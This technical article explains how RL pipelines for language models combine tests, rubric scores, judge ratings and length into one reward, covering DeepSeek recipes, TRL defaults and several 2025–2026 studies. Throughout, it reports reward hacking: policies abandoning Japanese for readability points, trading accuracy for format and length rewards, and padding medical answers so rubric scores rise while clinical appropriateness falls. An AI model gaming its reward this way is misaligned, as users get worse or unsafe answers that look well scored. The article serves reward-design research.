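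*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps the specialists and the division between kinds of task. DeepSeek grades tasks that are easy to verify with rules or test cases, and uses a judge with rubric-guided data for the rest. It replaced the conventional reward model, which outputs one score, with the policy itself. Reinforcement learning simultaneously trains the policy to write answers and to grade them.

DeepSeek says this makes the scoring highly robust and reduces the need for human annotation, but its description of the method includes no comparison with a separate judge to support the claim. The judge also changes during training, so the same answer may score differently in the first week and the third even if the rubric and reward weights stay the same.

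V4 has three modes with different amounts of reasoning, and DeepSeek trained specialists for each mode with a different length penalty and limit on text length. A user who selects a mode is therefore choosing between models whose training weighed length against success differently. The report does not state the weights.

The larger change comes afterwards. In V3.2, DeepSeek trained the general model on a mixture of rewards. In V4 it replaced that stage entirely with *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model generates its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that teacher models assign to each next token. More than ten specialists act as teachers. The quantity to minimise is

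L = w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + … + w_N D_N

where each D measures how far the student's probabilities are from those of one teacher. The weights, according to DeepSeek, typically depend on how important each specialist is. Their values do not appear alongside the formula.

This is also a weighted sum, but the weights set how much each teacher counts, such as a coding teacher or a writing teacher, rather than how much a test result or rubric score counts. Each teacher is a specialist that has already learned from its own reward, and the student never receives those rewards. DeepSeek can therefore merge the specialists without deciding how many rubric points equal a passed test. It still has to make such decisions when a specialist's own reward has more than one term, such as outcome and length.

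V4 seems to assign one teacher to each prompt, much as V3 assigned graders to questions, although the formula alone suggests that every teacher influences every answer. According to the report, the student learns from the specialist relevant to the task at hand. The engineers also sort the training samples by teacher so that only one teacher's output layer is in memory at a time, which makes sense if each sample has one teacher. If so, the weights set the relative influence of different kinds of prompt.

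DeepSeek's engineers also describe how training can favour short answers without any length term in the reward, a bias that checking the reward function alone would miss. Their cluster can interrupt jobs at any time. If the system restarted interrupted answers from the beginning, short answers would be more likely to finish, and the policy would drift towards writing less. They avoid this by saving every token as the policy generates it, so that an interrupted answer can continue where it stopped.

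### The recipes side by side

Research projects that don't train large general-purpose models sometimes use a rubric as the main reward. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a model to search for sources and write long, cited answers. Each question has its own rubric with a numerical weight for every criterion, and a judge scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. The paper argues that concrete criteria make scores depend less on a particular judge's biases. Because each question has its own weights, the relative importance of coverage and accuracy, for example, can differ between prompts.

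| Model or method | Date | Scores | How they combine | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 2024 | Verifier for mathematics or for checkable constraints | Assigned by prompt | None needed; a correct answer earns 10 |
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | 2024 | Rules and tests; reward model | Assigned by question | None needed |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 2025 | Accuracy; format | Sum for one answer | Equal |
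| *DR Tulu* | 2025 | Rubric marked by a judge | Several criteria for one answer | One per criterion |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, reasoning and agent prompts | 2025 | Outcome; length; language consistency | Together on one answer, rule not given | Not given |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, general prompts | 2025 | Rubric marked by a judge | Separate from the verified prompts | Not given |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, specialists | 2026 | Verifier or rubric; length | Verifier and rubric assigned by task; length applied as well | Not given |
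| *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* | 2026 | Programs and a judge | Weighted sum for one answer, with a gate | One per criterion |

Among these designs, only *Robust Rubric Rewards* clearly adds a program's check and an AI judge's rating together when scoring a single answer. The large DeepSeek models use them on separate prompts and add smaller terms, such as length, to the main score. A developer who wants to add a test result, a rubric score and a holistic rating for every answer can therefore reuse some of the reward components in these reports, but none of the weights.

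Even when a training recipe is fully published, the model's success doesn't show that its reward was well designed. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, cites a finding that random and even incorrect rewards can work as well as correct ones for some models, such as Qwen2.5-Math. A reward copied from a successful model may therefore have contributed little to that model's success.

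### What a training library does by default

Most of these decisions become a few lines of configuration. TRL is an open-source library from the company Hugging Face for training language models, and its documentation page *GRPO Trainer* describes its version of GRPO. A *reward function* in TRL is code that receives a batch of prompts and rollouts and returns one number, in any range, for each rollout. The user can pass several functions in a list, along with a setting called `reward_weights`.

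By default, TRL gives every reward function a weight of 1, adds the results and computes the advantages from the total. One unit of any score therefore counts as much as one unit of any other, whatever the units are. An alternative setting normalises each reward separately before adding them.

The four answers about date ranges show what this assumption can do. Suppose an engineer writes three functions that return the test result as 0 or 1, the rubric score from 0 to 1, and the judge's rating from 1 to 10, and then starts training:

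| Rollout | Tests | Rubric | Rating | Default total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.4 | 6 | 7.4 | −0.07 |
| B | 0 | 1.0 | 9 | 10.0 | +1.14 |
| C | 1 | 0.6 | 7 | 8.6 | +0.49 |
| D | 0 | 0.2 | 4 | 4.2 | −1.56 |

The update reinforces B, whose code does not work, more than twice as strongly as C, whose code works. It slightly discourages A, whose code also works. The engineer set no weights and may think the reward is neutral, but passing the tests adds only as much reward as one point of the judge's rating. Dividing the ratings by 10 before adding them would put A ahead of B, 2.0 to 1.9.

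TRL makes it easy to add together rewards with different ranges. Its list of reward functions can also include a trained reward model, which the user specifies by name, and TRL adds that model's output to the other rewards. The output doesn't have to lie between 0 and 1. Hugging Face's own examples also use different ranges. The sample function for matching a reference answer returns 1 or 0, while the one for a mixed dataset returns 1 or −1.

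The same interface can apply different reward functions to different prompts. A function can return `None`, Python's marker for a missing value, for prompts it does not cover, and TRL then leaves that function out of the calculation for that rollout. Hugging Face illustrates this with a dataset of mathematics and coding problems and one reward function for each type. The published example contains an error, because the dataset labels its coding problems "code" but the coding function checks for "coding". That function therefore returns `None` for every prompt. The mathematics function skips the coding problems as intended, so they receive no score.

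A missing value can also distort a sum. Suppose the judge times out on rollout C and the engineer's function returns `None` for it. C's total falls from 8.6 to 1.6, below D's, because leaving a term out of a sum has the same effect as scoring it 0. The update then discourages the group's best answer more than any other. Retrying the call or dropping the affected group can prevent this.

To help users notice such problems, TRL records the mean and standard deviation of each reward function and of the total. In the example above, the logs would show the ratings varying by almost two points within the group and the tests by half a point. TRL also records the fraction of samples that belong to groups where every total is the same, because the model learns nothing from those prompts.

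Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* provides a script for reproducing R1-Zero that uses an accuracy reward function and a format reward function, with 16 rollouts per prompt. The two count equally unless the user sets `reward_weights`. EasyDeL, another training library, follows the same convention and leaves its own optional `reward_weights` setting empty by default.

TRL also sets β, the coefficient of GRPO's penalty for moving away from the reference copy of the policy, to 0 by default, which switches the penalty off. Hugging Face cites several studies that found the penalty unnecessary, and Ackermann and colleagues note that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. Ackermann and colleagues warn that without the penalty, policies trained on reward models or judges risk reward hacking. A user who copies the default from a mathematics project to one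 with a judge therefore removes a safeguard without changing any reward function.

TRL's trainer for RLOO, a related algorithm, includes the penalty in the reward. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives the final reward as R − β × KL, where KL measures how far the policy's probabilities for that answer have moved from the reference copy's. When β is above 0, the penalty is one more term in the weighted sum, so doubling the scale of R halves the penalty's relative strength.

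### Formulas in fine-tuning services

OpenAI is closing its reinforcement fine-tuning service, which lets customers train some OpenAI models with their own graders. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide says new users no longer have access. A notice quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's community forum, gives January 6, 2027 as the last day existing active customers can run training jobs. OpenAI is also deprecating the graders.

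For those who can still use it, the service makes combining scores more explicit than TRL does. Each grader returns a number from 0 to 1. OpenAI calls a combination of several graders a *multigrader*, and its `calculate_output` field holds a formula that turns their results into one score, such as 0.6 × tests + 0.4 × rubric. The shared range prevents a 10-point rating from outweighing a test result just because its scale is larger. The weights may still be wrong, but anyone reviewing the configuration can see them in one line.

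OpenAI lists the parts of a model's response that a customer's grader can use: the output text, structured output, tool calls, the set of response choices and audio. Hidden reasoning is not on the list, so the grader cannot reward or penalise it directly unless the model repeats it in the output. These rules for customers' graders are not evidence of how OpenAI grades or weights anything when it trains its own models.

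Microsoft sells a version of the service through its cloud platform. In spring 2026, its *reinforcement fine tuning* documentation listed OpenAI's o4-mini as generally available for this training and GPT-5 as a private preview. Microsoft (2026) added GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it as judges in April. Customers must write the reward themselves by defining a grader before training can start, whereas TRL provides equal weights.

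## Setting the scales and weights, and what they encode

Leaving every weight at 1 sets an exchange rate between the scores as firmly as any other choice. Decision analysts call such a rate a value trade-off, and Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, describes trade-offs that express the decision maker's own values as essential to good decisions. In a weighted sum, if the first score falls by one unit, the second has to rise by

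w₁ / w₂

units to keep the total the same.

With the default weights in the date-range example, passing the test suite added as much to the reward as one extra point in the judge's raw rating, and so did a perfect rubric score. Few engineers would deliberately choose these trade-offs, but they result from the judge's longer scale.

### Units, ranges and the 1-to-10 rating

The obvious way to put the rating on the same scale as the other scores is to compute (rating − 1)/9, which maps 1 to 0 and 10 to 1.

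| Rollout | Tests | Rubric | Rescaled rating | Total with raw rating | Total with rescaled rating | Advantage after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 7.4 | 1.96 | +0.44 |
| B | 0 | 1.0 | 0.89 | 10.0 | 1.89 | +0.34 |
| C | 1 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 8.6 | 2.27 | +0.91 |
| D | 0 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 4.2 | 0.53 | −1.69 |

B, whose code fails its tests, drops from first place to third, but it trails A by only 0.07. Its advantage is positive, so the update still makes B's broken code more likely, though less strongly than before, when B's advantage was +1.14.

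This mistake is common outside machine learning too. Parnell and Trainor (2009), writing about how to choose between engineering designs, explain that a weight has to reflect both how important a score is and how far it can vary, and that many analysts consider only importance. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments in which people who were asked directly for the importance of each attribute gave answers that did not change with its range, although standard theory requires them to. An engineer makes the same mistake by deciding that style matters half as much as correctness and giving the raw rating a weight of 0.5, because the rating can then move the total by 4.5 while the tests can move it by only 1.

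It is safer for the team to compare changes across the full range of each score, such as turning a failed test suite into a passed one and raising a rating from 1 to 10. If the team values the first improvement twice as much as the second, and the tests have a weight of 1, then nine points of rating must add 0.5 to the total. The weight on the raw rating is then 1/18, or about 0.06.

Even this depends on which range the engineer has in mind. The formula (rating − 1)/9 uses the judge's whole scale. Suppose the pipeline instead rescaled the ratings and rubric scores so that the lowest value in the group became 0 and the highest became 1. A rating of 4 would become 0 and a 9 would become 1. The totals would be 1.65 for A, 2.00 for B, 2.10 for C and 0 for D, putting B ahead of A again with every weight still at 1. *Benefits of Global Scaling in Multicriteria Decision Analysis* recommends fixed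 scales because people should adjust their weights when the range of the options at hand changes, but they adjust them too little. In GRPO that range changes with every group of rollouts, and no one adjusts the weights between groups.

### How large a weight makes the tests come first

A team might want code that passes its tests to always earn a higher reward than code that fails. With the rescaled rating, the rubric and judge scores can each be up to 1 point higher for the failing code, so the tests need a weight above 2 to guarantee this. With the raw rating, the combined gap can reach 10 points (1 from the rubric and 9 from the judge), so the weight must exceed 10.

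Smaller weights are enough for these four answers. A ranks above B once the tests' weight exceeds 0.93, and B's advantage becomes negative once the weight exceeds 1.46. At 2.1, the advantages are +0.76 for A, −0.29 for B, +1.04 for C and −1.51 for D. Raising the weight also weakens the training signal for good explanations. A and C both work and differ only in how well they explain the code, and the gap between their advantages shrinks from 0.47 to 0.28 when the weight rises from 1 to 2.1.

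A test weight above 2 guarantees only that passing answers rank above failing ones. If every rollout in a group fails the tests, the tests add 0 to each total, so the failing program with the best explanation gets a positive advantage however large the test weight is.

### What a fixed weighted sum takes for granted

Adding scores with fixed weights assumes that a gain on one score can make up for a loss on another, at a rate that stays constant along each scale and doesn't depend on the remaining scores. It also assumes that the same rates suit every prompt and user. A team can sometimes defend these assumptions, but published training runs show the problems that arise when it can't.

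Adding scores together assumes that a gain in one can make up for a loss in another. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. They added a score for accuracy, from a trained metric called BLEURT, to a score for how easy the Japanese is to read. Under GRPO, one Llama model first avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. Given a sentence about how technology has changed people's lives, it returned a simpler sentence in English, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy, a total of 1.56. A clumsy Japanese translation from a model trained with a modified method scored 0.40 and 0.69, a total of 1.09. Accuracy would have needed almost five times the weight of readability for the Japanese translation to score higher.

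A milder trade between accuracy and readability may be acceptable. A Japanese model called Sarashina, trained on the same sum, lost 0.04 in average accuracy and gained 0.16 in readability, and GPT-4o-mini preferred its translations over the untrained model's in 66% of comparisons. The Llama model lost only slightly more accuracy, 0.05, but won just 36% of its comparisons. The two outcomes could not have been distinguished from the average scores alone.

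Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, added equally weighted rewards for a correct mathematics answer, the required format and an acceptable length. Under these weights, a wrong answer that meets the format and length requirements earns 2, twice as much as a correct answer that meets neither. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together rose by 0.70, about four times the drop in accuracy. None of the three rewards was faulty by itself, and anyone watching only the total would have thought training was going well.

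The assumption of a constant rate is hardest to defend for a model's ratings. A weighted sum adds the same reward for moving from 4 to 5 as from 8 to 9, although a judge may use those steps differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that reward models learn only from comparisons, so only the order of their scores is trustworthy. A gap of 0.6 might reflect a real difference in quality in one part of the scale and mean nothing in another, but under a fixed weight both gaps offset the same change in the test score. Exact scores can have this problem too. If B's code received credit for each test it passed, the ninth and tenth tests would each add 0.1, but only passing the tenth would give the user a function that handles every tested case.

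Some qualities are useful only in combination with others. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, rewarded programs equally for passing all their tests and for running in under 60 milliseconds. They measured pass@4, the share of problems for which at least one of four attempts is correct. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.459 before training, 0.593 after training on correctness alone, and 0.350 after training on the sum of the two rewards. Programs from the model trained on the sum ran in 63 milliseconds on average, compared with 486 under correctness alone, but many of them were wrong. The sum gave fast programs the full speed reward even when their results were wrong and therefore useless to the user. Similarly, B gets the full rubric score for explaining a function that doesn't work, and a confident explanation may even persuade the user to trust the function.

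Li and colleagues tested whether a small weight on the second reward would be safer, using a deliberately absurd second reward. They gave correctness a weight of 0.9 and put the remaining 0.1 on giving a negative final answer to a mathematics problem, which is right for only about 5% of the problems. The 4-billion-parameter model did not shift to negative answers, and its pass@4 reached 0.616, close to the 0.634 it reached when trained on correctness alone. A 1.7-billion-parameter model from the same family ended up giving negative answers 99.9% of the time, and its pass@4 fell to 0.040. The smaller model eventually collapsed in the same way at every weight they tried, from 0.1 to 0.5.

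Li and colleagues trace this to hard prompts. When no rollout in a group is correct, every reward is either 0 or 0.1. A wrong negative answer then gets as large an advantage as it would with a weight of 0.5, just as the 0.2 for programs that merely ran could count as much as a 1. So a weight that is safe on easy prompts can fail on hard ones, and which prompts are hard depends on the policy. Yuan and colleagues' equal weights also had opposite effects on two models. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks fell from 55.9% to 37.5% for an instruction-tuned Qwen model, but rose from 8.5% to 15.9% for a weaker base model from DeepSeek.

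Users also differ in what they need. Ichihara and colleagues note that readability matters for children and non-native speakers, and for everyone in an emergency such as a natural disaster. A legal translator would trade readability against accuracy very differently. In the date-range example, a student may need the explanation more than the code, while an experienced programmer may skip the explanation. A rubric written for the prompt can include different criteria for these two users, but a fixed weight between the rubric's total and the tests gives both the same compromise.

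### Whose judgment the weights carry

Physicians set the points in HealthBench, and *Rubrics as Rewards* sets its weights by hand. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to set them. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote about 100,000 questions from scientific and technical documents, each with a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. Its instructions required each weight to reflect the criterion's contribution to overall quality. Software then discarded examples with negative weights, missing fields or too small a total, but it could not detect weights that were correctly formatted yet unreasonable.

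Training on these rubrics raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on held-out questions from 26.1% to 71.7%. This gain doesn't test the weights, because the model that wrote the training rubrics also wrote the held-out ones, and the training judge marked the answers. A rise from 25.2% to 33.9% on the main set of GPQA questions, which have known answers, is better evidence that the method as a whole was useful. However, this result comes from a single training run, and Bhattarai and colleagues did not compare it with a run that used other weights.

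Expert weights also apply only within the rubric. A physician who gives one criterion 10 points and another 5 has compared those two criteria, but no one has asked the physician how many points a failed test or a low holistic rating is worth. Someone on the training team decides that later, when adding the rubric score to the other scores. Li and colleagues describe this step as an engineering choice that each project tunes for itself, on the assumption that some setting will work.

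A criterion's value relative to the tests can change without anyone deciding to change it. In the date-range rubric, a correct account of the method earns 2 of 5 points, so it adds 0.4 to the reward. If the rubric's author later adds five one-point criteria, the same account earns 2 of 10 points and adds 0.2. Its value relative to a passed test suite has halved, although its points and the weights in the training configuration are the same. An auditor who wants to know what a criterion is worth therefore needs each rubric's total points as well as the weights.

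### Why equal weights do not give equal influence

GRPO reacts to differences within a group, so a score influences the update only as far as it varies there. One way to measure this influence is to divide the variance of the totals among the scores. The share of score i is

wᵢ · Cov(rᵢ, R) / Var(R)

where Var(R) is the variance of the total reward in the group. Cov(rᵢ, R) is the covariance of the score with the total, which is large when answers that are above average on the score are also above average overall. The shares always add up to 100%, though one of them can be negative if a score mostly pulls against the others.

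| Score (each with a weight of 1) | Share with the raw rating | Share with the rescaled rating |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 5% | 51% |
| Rubric | 13% | 27% |
| Judge's rating | 82% | 22% |

With the raw rating, the judge's overall impression accounted for most of the differences that the policy learned from. Rescaling gives all three scores the same possible range, but their shares are still unequal because a test result is always at one end of its range, while the four rescaled ratings lie between 0.33 and 0.89. If all four answers had passed, the tests' share would have been zero. The weights in a configuration file are a poor guide to each score's influence, so an engineer has to compute the shares from real rollouts over many prompts.

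Ichihara and colleagues derived the corresponding formula for GRPO. In very large groups, the correlation between one score, rᵢ, and the advantage is Cov(rᵢ, R) divided by the product of the standard deviations of rᵢ and the combined reward R. For two unrelated scores with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the scores account for 4% and 96% of the variance.

A large share can also be mostly noise. In one of their simulations, an agent chose among 50 options and received three rewards for each choice. Each reward reflected the option's true value plus random noise, with a standard deviation of 10 for one reward, 1 for another and 0.1 for the third. Under GRPO the noisiest reward dominated, and the agent improved slowly or not at all on the more precise ones. Their remedy gives every score the same variance before adding them, so a precise score would count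 as much as a noisy one but no more.

Published rankings have the same problem. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, 2013) examined five composite indicators, including the United Nations' Human Development Index and two university league tables. A component's stated importance often differed greatly from its actual effect on the ranking. In some cases, the components were so correlated that no set of non-negative weights would have produced the stated importance.

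### Reward gain imbalance

Within a rubric, too, a criterion's weight can differ from its influence on the reward. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied judges that give each criterion a continuous score, the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". Probabilities of 0.80 for "Yes" and 0.20 for "No" give a score of 1.39. They define a criterion's *reward gain* Δ as the average score of answers that truly meet it minus the average score of those that don't. This gain varies across criteria. With Mistral-7B as the judge, it averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9. A criterion with weight w therefore has an effective weight of w × Δ in the reward.

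Suppose the judge scores the four criteria of the date-range rubric in this way and the engineer averages the scores with equal weights. The judge easily recognises an example of use, so that criterion has a gain of 10, while the other three have gains of 3. For simplicity, an unmet criterion scores 0. An answer that meets only the three low-gain criteria gets (3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25. An answer that meets only the example criterion gets 10/4 = 2.50, so it scores higher despite meeting fewer criteria.

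Fan and colleagues split the difference between any two rewards exactly into three parts:

Rᵢ − Rⱼ = B + G + E

B is the *base signal*, the difference that would remain if every criterion had the average gain. With K criteria, it equals the average gain times the difference in the number of criteria met, divided by K. G is the effect of unequal gains, and is positive if the criteria that only answer i meets have larger gains, relative to the average, than those that only answer j meets. E is the effect of the judge's remaining deviations from its typical scores. In the example, the average gain is 4.75, so B is 4.75 × 2/4 = 2.375 in favour of the thorough answer. G is −2.625 and E is 0, so the total is −0.25 and the two answers are ranked in the wrong order.

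Rescaling every criterion so that all the gains are equal can make the rewards order answers less accurately. When Fan and colleagues did this with Mistral-7B on a labelled dataset called PointRubric, the share of groups of answers that the rewards ordered entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though they used the true labels, which a training run would not have. Equalising removes G, but it also divides the judge's errors by the gain, so it amplifies the scores of low-gain criteria, which the judge can barely assess. In the example, an error of 1.5 would become 0.5 of a criterion where the gain is 3, but only 0.15 where the gain is 10.

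Unequal gains are also harmless for many pairs. When G was positive, the raw scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly, compared with 86.4% when it was negative. Fan and colleagues therefore limit the extreme scores and leave the gains unequal. Their method, *dual-centre clipping*, pools all the criterion scores in a group and splits them into a low and a high cluster, choosing the split that keeps scores closest to their cluster's median. It then raises any score below the low median to the low median and lowers any score above the high median to the high median. In the example, the two answers' pooled scores are four 0s, three 3s and a 10. The medians are 0 and 3, so the 10 becomes 3, and the thorough answer wins by 2.25 to 0.75.

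| Judge and dataset | Raw scores | Equalised gains | Dual-centre clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.3% | 70.3% | 77.2% |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.9% | 12.4% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.9% | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 37.0% | 22.0% | 42.1% |

The figures are the shares of groups ordered entirely correctly. Equalising lowers the share in all four settings. Clipping raises it in all four, but by only two groups out of 417 on PointRubric with the stronger judge. Much of the benefit comes from the upper limit: clipping only from above ordered 1,004 of 1,964 groups correctly, compared with 1,007 when clipping from both sides. Choosing a better judge made far more difference than equalising or clipping.

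The method did better in training than one might expect from these rankings. Fan and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on writing prompts with 31 or 32 criteria each, and repeated every run with three random seeds. On the benchmark WritingBench, which has its own grading model, the average score rose from 43.3 before training to 45.8 with raw scores, 48.5 with scores converted to probabilities and 52.2 with clipping. The experiment covers only one small policy and one type of task, but scores differed much more between methods than between seeds.

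They also tested whether importance weights work as intended. PointRubric gives its hard criteria a weight of 3 and its soft ones a weight of 1. The test used those weights to define the correct order, so using them in the reward should have helped. Across ten combinations of judge and scoring method, the share of correctly ordered groups rose in four, stayed the same in two and fell in four. Weights that a small network learned from labelled examples raised the share in nine, but learning them requires labels for every criterion.

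### Overlapping criteria and independent errors

A rubric can also give a quality extra weight by rewarding it under two criteria. If the date-range rubric had one criterion for stating the running time and another for discussing efficiency, a single sentence could meet both and earn two points. Neither criterion would look overweighted by itself. Bhattarai and colleagues write the reward gap between two answers as a weighted sum, in which the difference on each criterion is multiplied by that criterion's share of the total weight. In that formula, two criteria that always agree act as one criterion with their combined weight.

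The same happens between a rubric and a holistic rating. In the four date-range answers, the rubric scores and the judge's ratings correlate at 0.98, presumably because a judge who likes the explanation rates the whole answer highly. After rescaling, the two scores together account for 49% of the variance in the total. If they varied just as much but were uncorrelated, they would account for 31%. The engineer added the rating as a separate opinion, but it mostly rewards the explanation a second time.

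Repetition has one real benefit, which is that it can average out judging errors. If the judge's errors on each criterion are independent and have the same variance τ², the error in the rubric score has a variance of

τ² / M, where M = (w₁ + … + wₖ)² / (w₁² + … + wₖ²)

Bhattarai and colleagues call M the effective number of criteria. Four equally weighted criteria give M = 4. The date-range rubric, with weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1, gives M = 25/7, or about 3.6, so the variance of the error is 28% of that for a single criterion. Concentrating the weight on a few criteria reduces M and makes the score noisier.

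Errors that criteria share do not average out. If the errors on any two criteria have a correlation of 0.5, the variance in the date-range example falls only to 64%, and adding more criteria cannot bring it below 50%. Bhattarai and colleagues' judge reads the answer once and marks the whole rubric in one reply, so a misreading can easily affect several marks. Asking about the running time twice then counts it twice in the reward and corrects very little of the error.

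## Choosing between a weighted sum and a gate

GRPO requires one number per rollout. Developers can compute it as a weighted sum, but they can also multiply the scores, count one score only when another passes a threshold, or group several criteria so that they earn points only if all of them are met. These rules differ from a weighted sum in how much *compensation* they allow, or how far an answer can make up for a failed requirement with points earned on others.

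Suppose the engineer in the date-range example gates the reward on the tests. A rollout that passes the tests keeps its whole total, with the judge's rating rescaled to 0–1, and a rollout that fails them gets 0.

| Rollout | Tests | Sum | Advantage, sum | Gated total | Advantage, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | 1.96 | +0.44 | 1.96 | +0.85 |
| B | fail | 1.89 | +0.34 | 0 | −0.99 |
| C | pass | 2.27 | +0.91 | 2.27 | +1.14 |
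| D | fail | 0.53 | −1.69 | 0 | −0.99 |

B's explanation no longer adds to its reward, and the update discourages its broken code without any change to the weights. But B and D now get the same reward, although B's code fails only one edge case and D is poor on every score. The gate also removes the training signal from groups with no passing rollout, which are common on hard problems. If a policy solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, 44% of groups of 16 contain no passing rollout. At a 1% success rate, 85% of groups contain none. A sum would still reinforce the best-explained broken program in these groups, which may be worse than no update.

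With pass-or-fail tests, multiplying the three scores gives B and D 0, as the gate does. If the tests earn partial credit, however, B gets 0.9 × 1.0 × 0.89 = 0.80, while C, whose code works, gets 1 × 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.40. Multiplying keeps high scores from making up for a low one only when the low one is close to 0. Here the failed test lowers B's reward by only a tenth, and B's explanation more than makes up for that.

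### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

Liu and colleagues compared a smaller weight with a gate in the same training setup. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on about 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems. A correct final answer earned 1 point, and an answer of at most 4,000 tokens earned another. The length point was much easier to earn than the correctness point. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same two rewards reached nearly the full length score within about 100 steps, while its accuracy fell.

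An engineer who cares more about correctness than length would lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and reduced the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The share of AIME answers over the length limit moved by at most 1.3 percentage points at 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25.

They then paid the length point only for correct answers. With a weight of w on length, the possible rewards are:

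| Answer | Sum | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | w | 0 |
| Right and too long | 1 | 1 |
| Right and short | 1 + w | 1 + w |

Compared with a weighted sum, the gate changes only the reward for a short wrong answer. This matters most on hard problems, where every rollout may be wrong. The sum then favors the shorter rollouts based on length alone, even if the weight w on brevity is small.

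Liu and colleagues ran both versions with ordinary GRPO and with GDPO, their variant that normalises each score separately before adding.

| | Untrained | GRPO, sum | GRPO, gate | GDPO, sum | GDPO, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.3% | 53.1% | 57.7% |
| AIME, answers over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 29.2% | 0.2% | 12.3% |
| AMC, accuracy | 82.9% | 83.8% | 82.9% | 84.0% | 85.9% |
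| MATH, accuracy | 93.6% | 94.1% | 93.2% | 93.9% | 93.9% |

On AIME, the gate raised accuracy under both algorithms but also led to many more answers exceeding the length limit. Only the gated GDPO run beat the untrained model. Under ordinary GRPO, the gate lowered accuracy on AMC and MATH, two other sets of competition problems, and on one of the two remaining benchmarks. A gate on length therefore doesn't guarantee better answers, though it did make the policy less likely to trade accuracy for brevity.

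The gate also made the weights more useful. With the gate, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong answers on AIME and MATH. An engineer could then use the weight to adjust how much brevity matters among correct answers, which had not worked reliably without the gate.

### A higher rubric score and worse medical advice

In the length experiment, one score is clearly more important than the other. The same problem is harder to see in a rubric of 30 criteria, because the one criterion that decides whether an answer is safe may look like any other. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests what happens when a policy trains on a weighted sum of the scores from such a rubric, and whether combining them another way works better.

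The researchers trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on medical prompts from RubricHub, a public dataset of rubrics. They used GRPO with 8 rollouts per prompt for 300 steps, and repeated each run with three random seeds. One AI judge marked the criteria during training, and another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded the finished models on HealthBench using two scores. *Rubric coverage* is the score on the detailed criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate, physician-written criteria that were not used in training. These criteria cover whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

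Training on the sum raised the smaller model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The smaller model's answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. One criterion was to avoid a referral so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care. In a repeat of these runs, most of the drop in appropriateness came in the first 50 steps, when it fell from 55.8 to 35.9.

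In a weighted sum, each criterion contributes, on average, its weight times the probability that the policy meets it. A medical rubric can give the same weight to a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care and a reminder to drink water. The decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model often gets wrong, but the model can add the reminder to almost any answer. Collecting easy points is therefore probably the quickest way to raise the reward, and those points can offset a missed emergency.

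To separate this explanation from others, the researchers changed one part of the setup at a time:

| Smaller model's reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, strong penalty for leaving the reference model | 49.3 | 28.4 |
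| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric (rewritten groups) | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Appropriateness stayed at about 25 even after the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight, and deducted points for needless medical tests. Even at triple weight, an answer can make up for missing one critical criterion by meeting three ordinary ones.

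Halving the length limit did not help much either. Answers became 42% shorter on average, but appropriateness stayed about the same. The strong penalty (β = 0.04) preserved most of the original model's appropriateness, but coverage rose by less than two points, so the policy had learned little.

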